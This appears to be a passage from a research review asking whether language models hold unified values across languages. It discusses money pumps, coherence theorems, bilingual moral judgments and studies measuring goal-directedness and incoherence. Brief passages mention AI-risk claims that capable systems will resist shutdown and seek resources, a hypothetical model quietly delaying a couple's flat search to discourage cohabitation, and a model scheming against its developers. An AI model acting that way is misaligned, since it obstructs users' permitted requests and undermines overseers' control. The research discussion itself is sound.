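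Many of the changes may involve preferences that were already weak. *Mind the Gap* asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract and let them answer that two values were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. The models gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Rankings of 16 values based only on the firm answers matched the models' choices in concrete dilemmas much better than rankings based on forced answers did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many of them, because few firm choices remained. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* forced a choice every time, so some of its rank changes are probably between outcomes that the model barely distinguishes.

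People's decisions also depend partly on how the outcomes are described, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman established in work that *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) cites. Some instability is therefore compatible with having values, but models may be less stable than people. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play various characters and found that changing the topic altered how the characters ranked against each other on a value more than several years of growing up alters how people rank. That result concerns older models playing assigned roles, so it is weak evidence about the default assistant of a current model.

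### Short answers and long ones

The length of an answer can matter as well as its genre. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) compared the values behind models' quick decisions with those in their longer arguments. In one of the 1,360 dilemmas, Emma must choose between disclosing her health status, which reflects values such as honesty and courage, and keeping quiet, which reflects values such as privacy and independence. The researchers used the actions a model chose to infer how strongly it favoured each of 301 values. They then asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it considered most important, and inferred a second set of preferences from the order.

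Preferences from short answers correlated only weakly with those from long answers. Preferences from long answers with different numbers of arguments also correlated only weakly, although answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other more than with answers with 5. Post-training made the short and long answers somewhat more consistent with each other. The models were also more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and automation.

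This seems to be stronger evidence against stable values than the 0.96 is for them. But the method also adds noise. A writer may open with the most persuasive argument instead of the one that matters most to them, and GPT-4o may have misidentified the values in some arguments. One of the five models, OLMo 7B, ordered values inconsistently even when it answered the same prompt again, so the change in length can't be the only reason for its weak correlation. Nair and Wang acknowledge that they tested no model with more than 10 billion parameters. In *Mind the Gap*, firm abstract preferences matched concrete choices better in more capable models (ρ = 0.58), so larger models might be more consistent here too.

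### Is language special?

None of these experiments varied the language, so they can't show whether it matters more than the task. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared language with other changes to the prompt. It gave four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey and measured how far their answers moved from the ones they gave in English, on a scale from 0 to 1:

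| Prompt | Shift from the English answer |
|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.105–0.137 |
| User is from the country | 0.150–0.169 |
| Model plays a person from the country | 0.192–0.216 |
| Model predicts how a person from the country would answer | 0.209–0.261 |

The prompts that named a country were also in the local language. Switching language alone moved the answers at least 70% as far as language and the user's country together. But for three of the four models, switching language alone left the answers slightly further from local opinion on average. The last two prompts had larger effects, but they ask about someone else's values, so the answers ought to change more.

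Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, found a case where language mattered far more than anything else they varied. They told six models to decide, on a user's behalf, whether to accept a partial refund for waiting an extra hour for an appointment. The price of the wait was the refund at which a model said yes half the time. Three of the models gave these prices:

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
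|---|---|---|---|
| English | €0.96 | €5.32 | €11.09 |
| English, written in the first person | €0.92 | €2.49 | €6.74 |
| English, appointment with a lawyer | €0.96 | €8.90 | €12.60 |
| French | €6.14 | €7.40 | €16.34 |
| Dutch | €1.72 | €10.88 | €29.99 |
| Chinese | over €1,000 | €4.76 | €5.94 |

GPT-4o's price changed about as much with the prompt's framing as with its language. It roughly doubled in Dutch and roughly halved when the English prompt was in the first person. Llama's price hardly changed in English, regardless of the appointment, but rose more than a thousandfold in Chinese.

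Cedro and colleagues doubt that the models were inferring the local cost of living, since the prices don't follow it. Llama may just tend to answer "no" in Chinese, as Llama 4 Maverick seemed to favour "yes" in Italian on the Swiss referendums. Its Chinese price probably doesn't reflect a view about the value of an hour. Reversing the question, so that "yes" meant turning the money down, would show whether Llama was rejecting the offer or just favouring "no".

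## Must an agent with unified goals answer alike in every language?

In Cedro and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B accepted less than €1 for an extra hour's wait when prompted in English, but required more than €1,000 when prompted in Chinese. Suppose these prices reflected real preferences, and the model would pay as much to avoid an hour's wait as it would charge for one. Someone could pay it €1 in English to take the later appointment, then charge it €1,000 in Chinese to get the earlier one back. The model's user would end up with the original appointment and €999 less.

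Philosophers and economists call this a money pump, and many of them think preferences that can be exploited this way are irrational. That suggests an argument against unified goals, because a system with one set of ends shouldn't pay to end up where it started. But giving different answers in two languages isn't enough to make a money pump work.

### Paying to end up where you started

Suppose an assistant manages a charity's only grant and has $100 for expenses. The grant can go to a project that helps unmarried couples rent a first home (A) or to one that helps them pay for a wedding (B). The assistant prefers A to B in English and B to A in Arabic. The grant is initially assigned to B, and a broker charges $1 each time the assistant redirects it.

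| Offer | Language | Who has the grant | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | B | $100 |
| 1 | English | A | $99 |
| 2 | Arabic | B | $98 |
| 3 | English | A | $97 |
| 4 | Arabic | B | $96 |

Each swap looks like an improvement in the language the assistant is using at the time. After n round trips, B still has the grant and the assistant has 100 − 2n dollars. But in either language, the assistant would rather have B and $100 than B and $96, the result of two round trips. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), calls a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The assistant's strategy is dominated in this sense, because refusing every offer would have left B with the grant and the assistant with $100.

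The broker can take more money when the assistant's preferences are stronger. If the assistant would pay at most e dollars for A in English and at most a dollars for B in Arabic, a round trip can cost it up to e + a dollars. If each preference is worth only ten cents, the assistant will refuse a $1 fee and the pump stops immediately. Reversals between options that a model values almost equally are therefore almost harmless.

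A pump can also work in a single language if the assistant's choices vary randomly. Suppose the assistant chooses A 84% of the time in English and B 84% of the time in Arabic, and chooses afresh at each offer. A broker who switches between the two languages needs an average of 1/0.84 + 1/0.84 ≈ 2.4 offers to complete a round trip. A broker who uses only English needs 1/0.84 + 1/0.16 ≈ 7.4, so the pump still works, but at about a third of the speed.

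Falling for a money pump doesn't show that a system has no goals. A married couple could lose money in the same way if one spouse kept paying from their joint account to change their sofa order to red and the other kept paying to change it back to blue. Each spouse would have coherent preferences, even though the household as a whole would not. The assistant could likewise have coherent goals in English and different coherent goals in Arabic.

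### Foresight and separate conversations

Suppose the assistant knows that the broker will make one offer in English and then one in Arabic. Reasoning backwards, it can see that if A has the grant when the Arabic offer comes, it will pay $1 to return the grant to B. B therefore ends up with the grant either way, but the assistant has $98 left if it pays $1 for the English offer and $100 if it refuses. So it refuses, even though it prefers A in English.

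Thornley points out that an agent may fall for a money pump only because it doesn't know which offers are coming or can't reason backwards, in which case its preferences may be fine. Language models often lack this kind of knowledge, since a model answering an Arabic request may have no record of an earlier English one. But forgetting alone wouldn't make a model lose money repeatedly. An assistant that always preferred A would pay once to get it and then refuse to switch back, even if it forgot every conversation.

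The broker also has to put the same decision to the assistant in both languages, which rarely happens. A model could have opposite preferences in English and Arabic for years without losing anything, because its English and Arabic users are mostly different people making separate decisions. But that depends on how the model is used, which could change. If a company let copies of the model manage a shared budget in several languages, the copies might keep undoing one another's changes even without a broker.

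An assistant that foresees the loss can avoid it, but its preferences still conflict. In English, it might pay extra to make the grant to A permanent before anyone raises the matter in Arabic, as a smoker might give away her cigarettes before a party. A system that takes precautions against its own choices in another language has goals in each language, but they are not unified.

### When the outcomes really differ

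An agent can also have unified goals and choose differently because the outcomes are different. Suppose a model judges cohabitation by how it will affect the couple, and the main risk is a serious conflict with their relatives. If p is the probability of such a conflict, its score might be

score = 90 − 75p.

If the model expects a probability of 0.2 when the question is in English and 0.6 when it is in Arabic, the scores are 75 and 45. The values are identical and only the expectations differ. If the prompt stated that both families approved, so that p was 0, the model would answer 90 in both languages.

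This explanation doesn't work for the grant, because the same couples benefit whichever language the broker uses. We could remove the contradiction by counting "A, after a request in English" and "A, after a request in Arabic" as different outcomes, but we could defend any behaviour that way.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple construction that proves this. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the system's next action. Then define

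U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the system does, it gets the highest possible utility. By this measure, the assistant that redirected the grant four times paid $4 for four things it wanted, so it wasn't exploited. A robot that only twitched would also be a perfect maximizer, so calling a system coherent because some utility function fits it is uninformative.

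A utility function is informative when it is much shorter than the list of choices it explains. Shah's construction needs an entry for every choice, so it explains nothing. Comparing every pair of the 500 events in *Utility Engineering* in seven languages would take 873,250 choices. A single utility function would cover them with 500 numbers, one per event, while a separate function for each language would take 3,500. One shared function, with adjustments to ten contested outcomes in each of the six other languages, would take 560. If those 560 numbers predicted new choices as well as the 3,500 did, that would be evidence for one set of priorities with some exceptions in particular languages.

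### What is the chooser trying to do?

We can't tell which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about by counting numbers. The economist Amartya Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell from choices alone either. In his view, judging whether choices are consistent requires referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

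Whether a set of choices is consistent depends on the chooser's aims. A dinner guest might take an apple when there are two in the bowl but nothing when there is only one. Her choices are inconsistent if all she wants is to eat apples, since an apple was available both times, but consistent if she also thinks it rude to take the last one.

This makes it circular to infer a model's goals from the consistency of its answers, because we need to know the goals to decide whether the answers are consistent. We can avoid this by looking for other evidence of the goals. If the guest also leaves the last biscuit and the last seat for others, her manners are a good explanation, but we should doubt it if she takes both.

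The same check applies to the two cohabitation scores. If the Arabic score is lower because the model expects trouble with relatives, the model should also predict more disapproval when asked in Arabic how relatives usually react. Mentioning disapproving relatives in an English prompt should also lower the score. If neither happens, concern about relatives is an excuse the interpreter has added.

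### Will more capable systems become coherent?

Some writers on AI risk expect inconsistencies like these to disappear as systems improve. They argue that an agent risks choosing dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility, and that highly capable systems will avoid such strategies. They often add that these systems will pursue goals, seek resources and resist shutdown. If they are right, cross-lingual reversals are a defect that better models will not have.

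The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The best-known theorem here comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It establishes that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
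- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative to winning is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The assistant's preferences could satisfy all four within each language, but not when pooled across languages.

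Thornley objects that this theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies, and that the other theorems people cite don't prove the claim either. Some constrain only an agent's beliefs. Another, the complete class theorem, concerns dominated strategies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to prove the claim, but they need further assumptions, which Thornley thinks may be false.

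The most doubtful assumption is that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But you might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg might not make you prefer it. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

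An agent with a gap could still end up worse off by swapping A for B, then B for a slightly worse version of A, but its preferences don't force it to make the second swap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing something worse than an option the agent has already turned down. No money pump aimed at incomplete preferences can exploit an agent that follows this policy. The agent also never has to act against its preferences, provided they are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards.

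The assistant might have a gap in its preferences between A and B, with the language only determining which one it picks. If it followed Thornley's policy, it would accept the first offer and hold A and $99. It would then refuse the Arabic offer of B and $98, because it had already turned down B and $100. An assistant with a firm preference for B in Arabic could refuse only by acting against that preference. So the policy protects a system with gaps in its preferences much better than one whose preferences reverse. The policy also requires the assistant to remember in Arabic what it turned down in English.

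One reply to Thornley is that "coherence theorem" can be used more loosely for any result of the form "if an agent avoids this kind of self-defeating behaviour, it has that kind of consistency". Such results exist, so part of the dispute is about the term. But a looser definition doesn't show that capable systems must have complete preferences.

Shah has a different objection, which would hold even if the theorems were as strong as people claim. Since any behaviour maximizes some utility function, maximizing one doesn't imply having goals in the ordinary sense. Shah argues only against inferring goals from intelligence, which leaves open that people may deliberately build systems with goals.

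A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts this reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) also defends a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where she argues that coherence arguments show a pressure towards goals but don't prove that an agent has them.

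Training is one plausible source of such pressure. When developers reward a model for the results of long tasks, it gets less reward if it undoes its own work, so training should make this less common. Shah's objection to the mathematics still applies, because the developers' choice of reward is what makes outcomes matter.

This pressure would reduce conflicts between languages only if the training tasks included them. A programming task penalizes a model that deletes what it has just written. Few tasks probably penalize a model for making one decision in English and the opposite one in Arabic. Models may therefore become much more coherent within a task while still reversing their decisions between languages.

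### People who use two languages

Bilingual people are a useful comparison because their moral judgments can change with the language they are using, yet we don't usually think that learning Spanish gives someone a second set of goals. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with the footbridge dilemma, in which a train will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man onto the track to stop it. In the first, with 317 people, 20% said they would push him when they read the dilemma in their native language and 33% when they read it in a foreign one. In the second, with 725 people, the figures were 18% and 44%.

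The second experiment used native speakers of both English and Spanish, which separates the effect of a particular language from the effect of its being foreign. The table gives the share who would push the man:

| | Dilemma in English | Dilemma in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |

Each group pushed more often in its foreign language. If Spanish called up values that favour the common good, both groups should have pushed more often in Spanish. In a less emotional version, where pulling a switch diverts the train towards one person, 81% chose to pull it in their native language and 80% in a foreign one. If the harder language had made people answer at random, the second figure would have moved towards 50%.

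Each person answered in only one language, so the experiment can't show who would have answered differently in the other. If the groups were otherwise alike, between 26% (44 − 18) and 62% (44 + 18) of people would answer the footbridge dilemma differently in their two languages.

Later research suggests the effect is smaller. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 97 results from 9,672 people and found an average difference of 0.23 standard deviations. The difference was 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, and there was no reliable effect for impersonal ones. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis that also found an effect only in personal dilemmas, where it was very small. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no effect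 when 52 students who had spoken Catalan and Spanish from an early age judged dilemmas in both languages, but a study of that size could easily miss a small difference.

The cause is also uncertain. Costa and colleagues think a foreign language dulls emotion, so that pushing the man feels less terrible. They found a larger effect in people who rated themselves less proficient, but *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found no influence of proficiency across the experiments it combined. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) found that a foreign language weakened emotions in both the footbridge and the switch dilemmas, although only the footbridge answers changed. Geipel and colleagues propose that a foreign language makes social and moral norms harder to bring to mind. On either explanation,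 someone could keep the same principles and apply them differently, because the language affects which considerations influence the judgment.

Bilingual people's responses can also shift towards the culture of the language they are using, which is closer to what researchers suspect happens in language models. *The effects of language use on responses in English/East Asian bilingual individuals* (2024) combined 269 results from 6,693 people whom researchers had assigned to one language or the other. On average, their responses shifted 0.27 standard deviations towards the norms of that language's culture. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person answering in English would give a more typically English response than a random person answering in the East Asian language about 58% of the time.

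People's values can also shift with language. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* describes a survey in which Hong Kong managers answered more like American managers when the survey was in English, rating tradition and conformity as less important and achievement and pleasure as more important. *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit* treats such shifts as a way people adapt to the norms around them, but finds that they can make a person seem less authentic in Western settings.

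These studies show that an agent with unified goals can answer differently in two languages, but not that a model that answers differently has unified goals. We believe a bilingual person has unified goals because of other evidence. She has one body and one bank account, and she remembers in Spanish what she promised in English. If someone points out that her two answers conflict, she can reconsider and keep to her decision in both languages. A model's English and Arabic conversations run on the same network, but they often share no memory or continuing project.

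Models also learn languages differently from bilingual people, who usually learn a second language after forming values. A model learns many languages from millions of authors who disagree, so it has no comparable initial outlook to carry from one language into the others. We also do not know whether anything in a model corresponds to the dulled emotions of someone using a foreign language.

Researchers could apply the crossed design of Costa and colleagues by comparing a model trained mainly on English with one trained mainly on Chinese. When the prompt goes from English to Chinese, the two models' answers should change in opposite directions if unfamiliarity with the language causes the shift, and in the same direction if the content of Chinese writing causes it.

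### Stable patterns of variation

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality when they expected an aggressive child to be more aggressive than others in every situation, but found that people's rankings changed a great deal between situations. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argue that this variation can itself be part of a stable personality. One child may be aggressive when an adult warns him but not when another child approaches him, and a second child may show the reverse pattern.

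Their evidence comes from a six-week summer camp where researchers observed each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded behaviour in five situations, such as when a peer teased the child or an adult praised him. For each situation, they measured how far each child was above or below the group average, which removed the effect of situations that provoke everyone. They then compared each child's pattern across two separate sets of occasions. If the remaining variation were only noise, the two patterns should be unrelated on average.

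Mischel and Shoda illustrate the method with two children. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than average when another child approached him in a friendly way. The correlation between his two patterns was 0.89. For Child 28 it was 0.49, so some children's patterns are much steadier than others'.

Researchers could do the same with a language model. Suppose they score cohabitation in five languages and subtract the average score of several other models in each language, then repeat the test with new wordings:

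| | English | French | Hindi | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of wordings | +8 | +2 | 0 | −12 | +2 |
| Second set of wordings | +6 | +4 | −2 | −10 | +2 |

Each row averages 0, so the correlation is

r = (48 + 8 + 0 + 120 + 4) / √(216 × 160) = 180 / 185.9 ≈ 0.97.

A pattern this stable would be strong evidence against the reading that the model has no stable values. It wouldn't help us choose between the other two readings, because a model with five unrelated sets of values would also produce the same pattern each time. Mischel and Shoda could attribute a stable pattern to one personality because each pattern came from one child.

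Their way of defining situations is more useful for that purpose. They looked for features that mattered to the children, such as being teased, which can occur anywhere. They didn't define situations by place, such as the dining hall or the woodworking class, because a pattern tied to one place predicts nothing elsewhere. Describing a prompt as "in Arabic" is like describing a child's situation as "in the dining hall". If what matters is that the reader seems religious, the model should respond in the same way to an English prompt from a religious reader. An explanation that names the relevant feature can predict answers in untested contexts.

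### Whose goals would they be?

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win. On this view, which is associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, once such a hypothesis explains a model's behaviour well, there is no further question about whether the model really wants anything. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on this view, very simple creatures could have these attitudes, and having them doesn't require consciousness.

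Under interpretationism, whether a model has unified goals depends on which explanation of its answers is better. One explanation is that the model has a single set of desires, but its beliefs about the reader vary with the language. Another is that it has separate desires in each language. The better explanation predicts more answers with fewer special assumptions, and which one is better may differ between models. A single set of desires could explain GPT-5.4's Swiss votes, which hardly changed with the language, but would explain Mistral's much less well.

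Sometimes two explanations fit a model's behavior equally well. An interpretationist could then say that there is no fact about which is correct. Those who think desires are particular states inside a system would look for the answer in the network. Goldstein and Levinstein examine both models' internal representations and their dispositions to act.

Anyone attributing goals to a language model also has to decide whether to explain the behaviour of the Assistant or of the whole network. The Assistant may give the same kind of advice in every language, while the same network, asked to write a novel, produces a villain who would give the opposite advice. Unified goals are much more plausible if we count only the Assistant's answers. If we also count the villain's lines, no ordinary set of values fits the network, though an aim such as "continue the text convincingly" might.

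The money pump makes this choice less arbitrary, because it is a failure for whoever loses the money and could have avoided the loss. If each Arabic and English conversation handles its own user's affairs, no single agent loses money when they disagree. But it makes sense to treat the Assistant as one agent, and its reversals as mistakes, if it manages one budget in both languages and keeps a record of earlier decisions. A model may therefore have more reason to be consistent in some jobs than in others.

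### Telling one disposition from several

The three readings predict different results from the same tests:

| Test | One disposition | Several value sets | No stable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the questions with new wordings | Same pattern across languages | Same pattern across languages | Pattern changes |
| State the facts that the language might suggest | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap depends on the wording |
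| Predict answers on new topics | One rule works in every language | Each language needs its own rule | No rule works well |
| Show the model both answers and ask for one decision | Same decision in both languages | Decision depends on the language | Decision depends on the wording |

The second test works only if researchers have correctly guessed which facts matter. If the answers still differ between languages after researchers state that the relatives approve, the model may have been responding to the reader's religion instead. Defenders of the one-disposition reading should therefore name the relevant fact before the test.

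The fourth test can also mislead. A model might choose the same answer in both languages because developers trained it to defend liberal views whenever challenged, even though it never applies them in ordinary Arabic conversations. Researchers would have to check whether the decision affects the model's later choices. We would also expect a bilingual person's real change of mind to last beyond the conversation.

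Passing all four tests would still not prove that a model has unified goals, because not every disposition is a goal. Suppose a model always answers as a typical writer in the prompt language would. This single rule could predict its answers on new topics in every language. But it could also make the model recommend A in English and B in Arabic, even though the two recommendations serve no common goal. To count as a goal, the rule would have to guide how the model responds to obstacles. A model with the goal of sounding like a typical Arabic writer would look for examples of Arabic writing when it was unsure, whereas a model with only the habit would answer without looking and get it wrong.

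## Do models pursue goals in action even when their stated values vary?

Suppose an unmarried couple asks the model that rates cohabitation 45 in Arabic to find them a flat. The search takes dozens of steps, such as checking listings, writing to landlords and filling in forms. A model with the goal of discouraging cohabitation could delay the search at many of these steps, but we can't tell from the rating of 45 whether this model would.

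### Stated values and chosen actions

The values models state can differ widely from the values their choices imply. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values they favoured, and separately inferred their priorities from the actions they chose in dilemmas. The stated and inferred rankings were slightly negatively correlated (−0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude). Both models ranked privacy 14th in their stated preferences, but it ranked first in their choices.

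The models' choices were also more consistent than their statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude's stated priorities scored 0.55 across five wordings of the question, and the priorities behind its choices scored 0.76 across five kinds of situation. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.63 and 0.69. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) also found substantial gaps between stated values and actions in six models, and the gaps varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

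Picking an action in a dilemma has no consequences for the model, though. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made twenty models carry out the tasks they chose. In one version, the models had "free time" to use a web search tool and a command line however they liked. Models from ten providers had similar preferences, and they tended to avoid obscenity and questions specific to one region. But choosing a task is a single decision, and pursuing a goal also requires persisting and dealing with obstacles.

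### Measuring goal-directedness

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means that the agent does no better than chance.

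In one task, the agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. Every measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful agent would measure each block repeatedly. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If an agent could reach 18 cm with its measuring skills but built towers of 17.1 cm, its score would be (17.1 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.7. To estimate the height each model could reach (R*), the researchers tested how accurately it measured blocks when that was its only job, then simulated the towers it would have built with the same accuracy.

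Most of the eight models, which date from 2023 to early 2025, scored below 1. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat.

A comparison of languages would need this correction for ability. A model that builds shorter towers when instructed in Swahili may simply understand Swahili less well. If researchers measured R* separately in each language, the model could get the same score in both.

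However, the researchers gave the models their goal. A score of 1 shows that a model does what it is asked as well as it can, which a model with no goals of its own could also do.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse in a maze that may or may not be looking for cheese. If there is no cheese, wandering at random serves that goal as well as any other behavior. If the mouse finds and eats some cheese, it may have wanted that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

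The same problem arises with languages. An agent that helps couples in both English and Arabic may aim to help its users, or to help them in ways their neighbours would approve of. Experiments can narrow the possibilities, for example by replacing the cheese with bread or by giving the agent a user whose neighbours object. They can rule out the alternative descriptions of the goal that matter for a particular decision, though not every alternative.

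### An agent in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined what happens inside the model. Their agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from completely open to mazes.

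The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this if the agent was responding to the position of the goal rather than following a habit such as moving right.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. So the agent pursued the goal it was given, but an association from training sometimes diverted it.

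To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from its internal activity. Using activity from before the model reasoned about its move, the best probe identified about 70 to 75% of the squares correctly. It was poor at identifying walls, but it located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a random move would pass the same test. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually lead closer to the goal. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one (87% against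 82.5%).

Another probe was used to test for plans by predicting the model's moves. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, though, because a path often runs straight for several squares.

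To check whether the model used this information, the researchers altered the activity in a single layer, but the agent's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, at particular places in the prompt.

The experiment did not compare languages, but it would be easy to adapt by keeping the same grid and changing the instructions from English to Arabic. If the agent still headed for the goal square, its assigned goal would have carried over between languages.

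### A target the model never writes down

The agent in the maze could read its goal in the prompt before every move. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to a target that the text doesn't identify. The researchers gave a model ten numbers, or ten entities from various categories, and told it to choose one secretly. Another model then tried to identify the target with yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which target it had chosen, so the original game continued without that question.

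The table shows how often the reported target changed from one turn to the next:

| Model | Numbers | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

Versions of these models that reasoned before answering did not reliably do better. The target changed at least once in nearly every game, unless the researchers put it into the conversation.

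GPT-4o's answers never contradicted one another, even though its target kept changing. Suppose it has said that its target is an even number above 50. Both 62 and 84 fit that description, so it can switch from one to the other without contradicting itself. Consistent answers therefore don't prove that the model kept a single target.

The model may never have settled on a target. Each time the researchers asked, it could have picked any option that fitted the conversation so far. Luo and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5 to stay close to its first report, which cut the rate at which its reported target changed from 37% to 14%. But a judge model still found contradictions in every game. The trained model reported a more stable target but didn't use it to answer the questions, so the target wasn't functioning as a goal.

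Also, unlike a number chosen on the spot, a value learned in training can affect every conversation, including one in another language. The game is therefore weak evidence against stable values, though it is stronger evidence that agents don't reliably keep to decisions they haven't written down.

### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divide a model's error into two parts:

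error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the target, and variance is how much the answers spread around their own average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose the target is 0 and a model alternates between answers of 1 and 3. Its average is 2, so bias² is 4. Each answer is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1. The error is the sum of the two, 5, and the incoherence is the variance's share of that error, 1/5 or 20%. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a similar split based on the probabilities of the options.

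The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly in most cases, and averaging several attempts reduced it more.

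Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

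Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry". They still worry about models that coherently pursue a badly chosen training goal.

The AI safety writer RobertM argues in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with goals. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model that almost never fails can score close to 100% if its few failures are random. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0%, although it isn't pursuing anything. One commenter adds that acting unpredictably is the best strategy in some games, and the measure would count this as variance.

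RobertM also argues that larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments, but that the paper emphasized those in which they were less coherent. In reply, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another defended the measure, arguing that a model scheming against its developers would consistently produce an outcome they did not want, which would count as bias. However, it would count as bias only if the test detected that outcome.

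*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about long reasoning. On some questions, a short argument may justify only one answer, while a long one can justify several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the nature of the question, regardless of which model answered it.

### Pooling two languages

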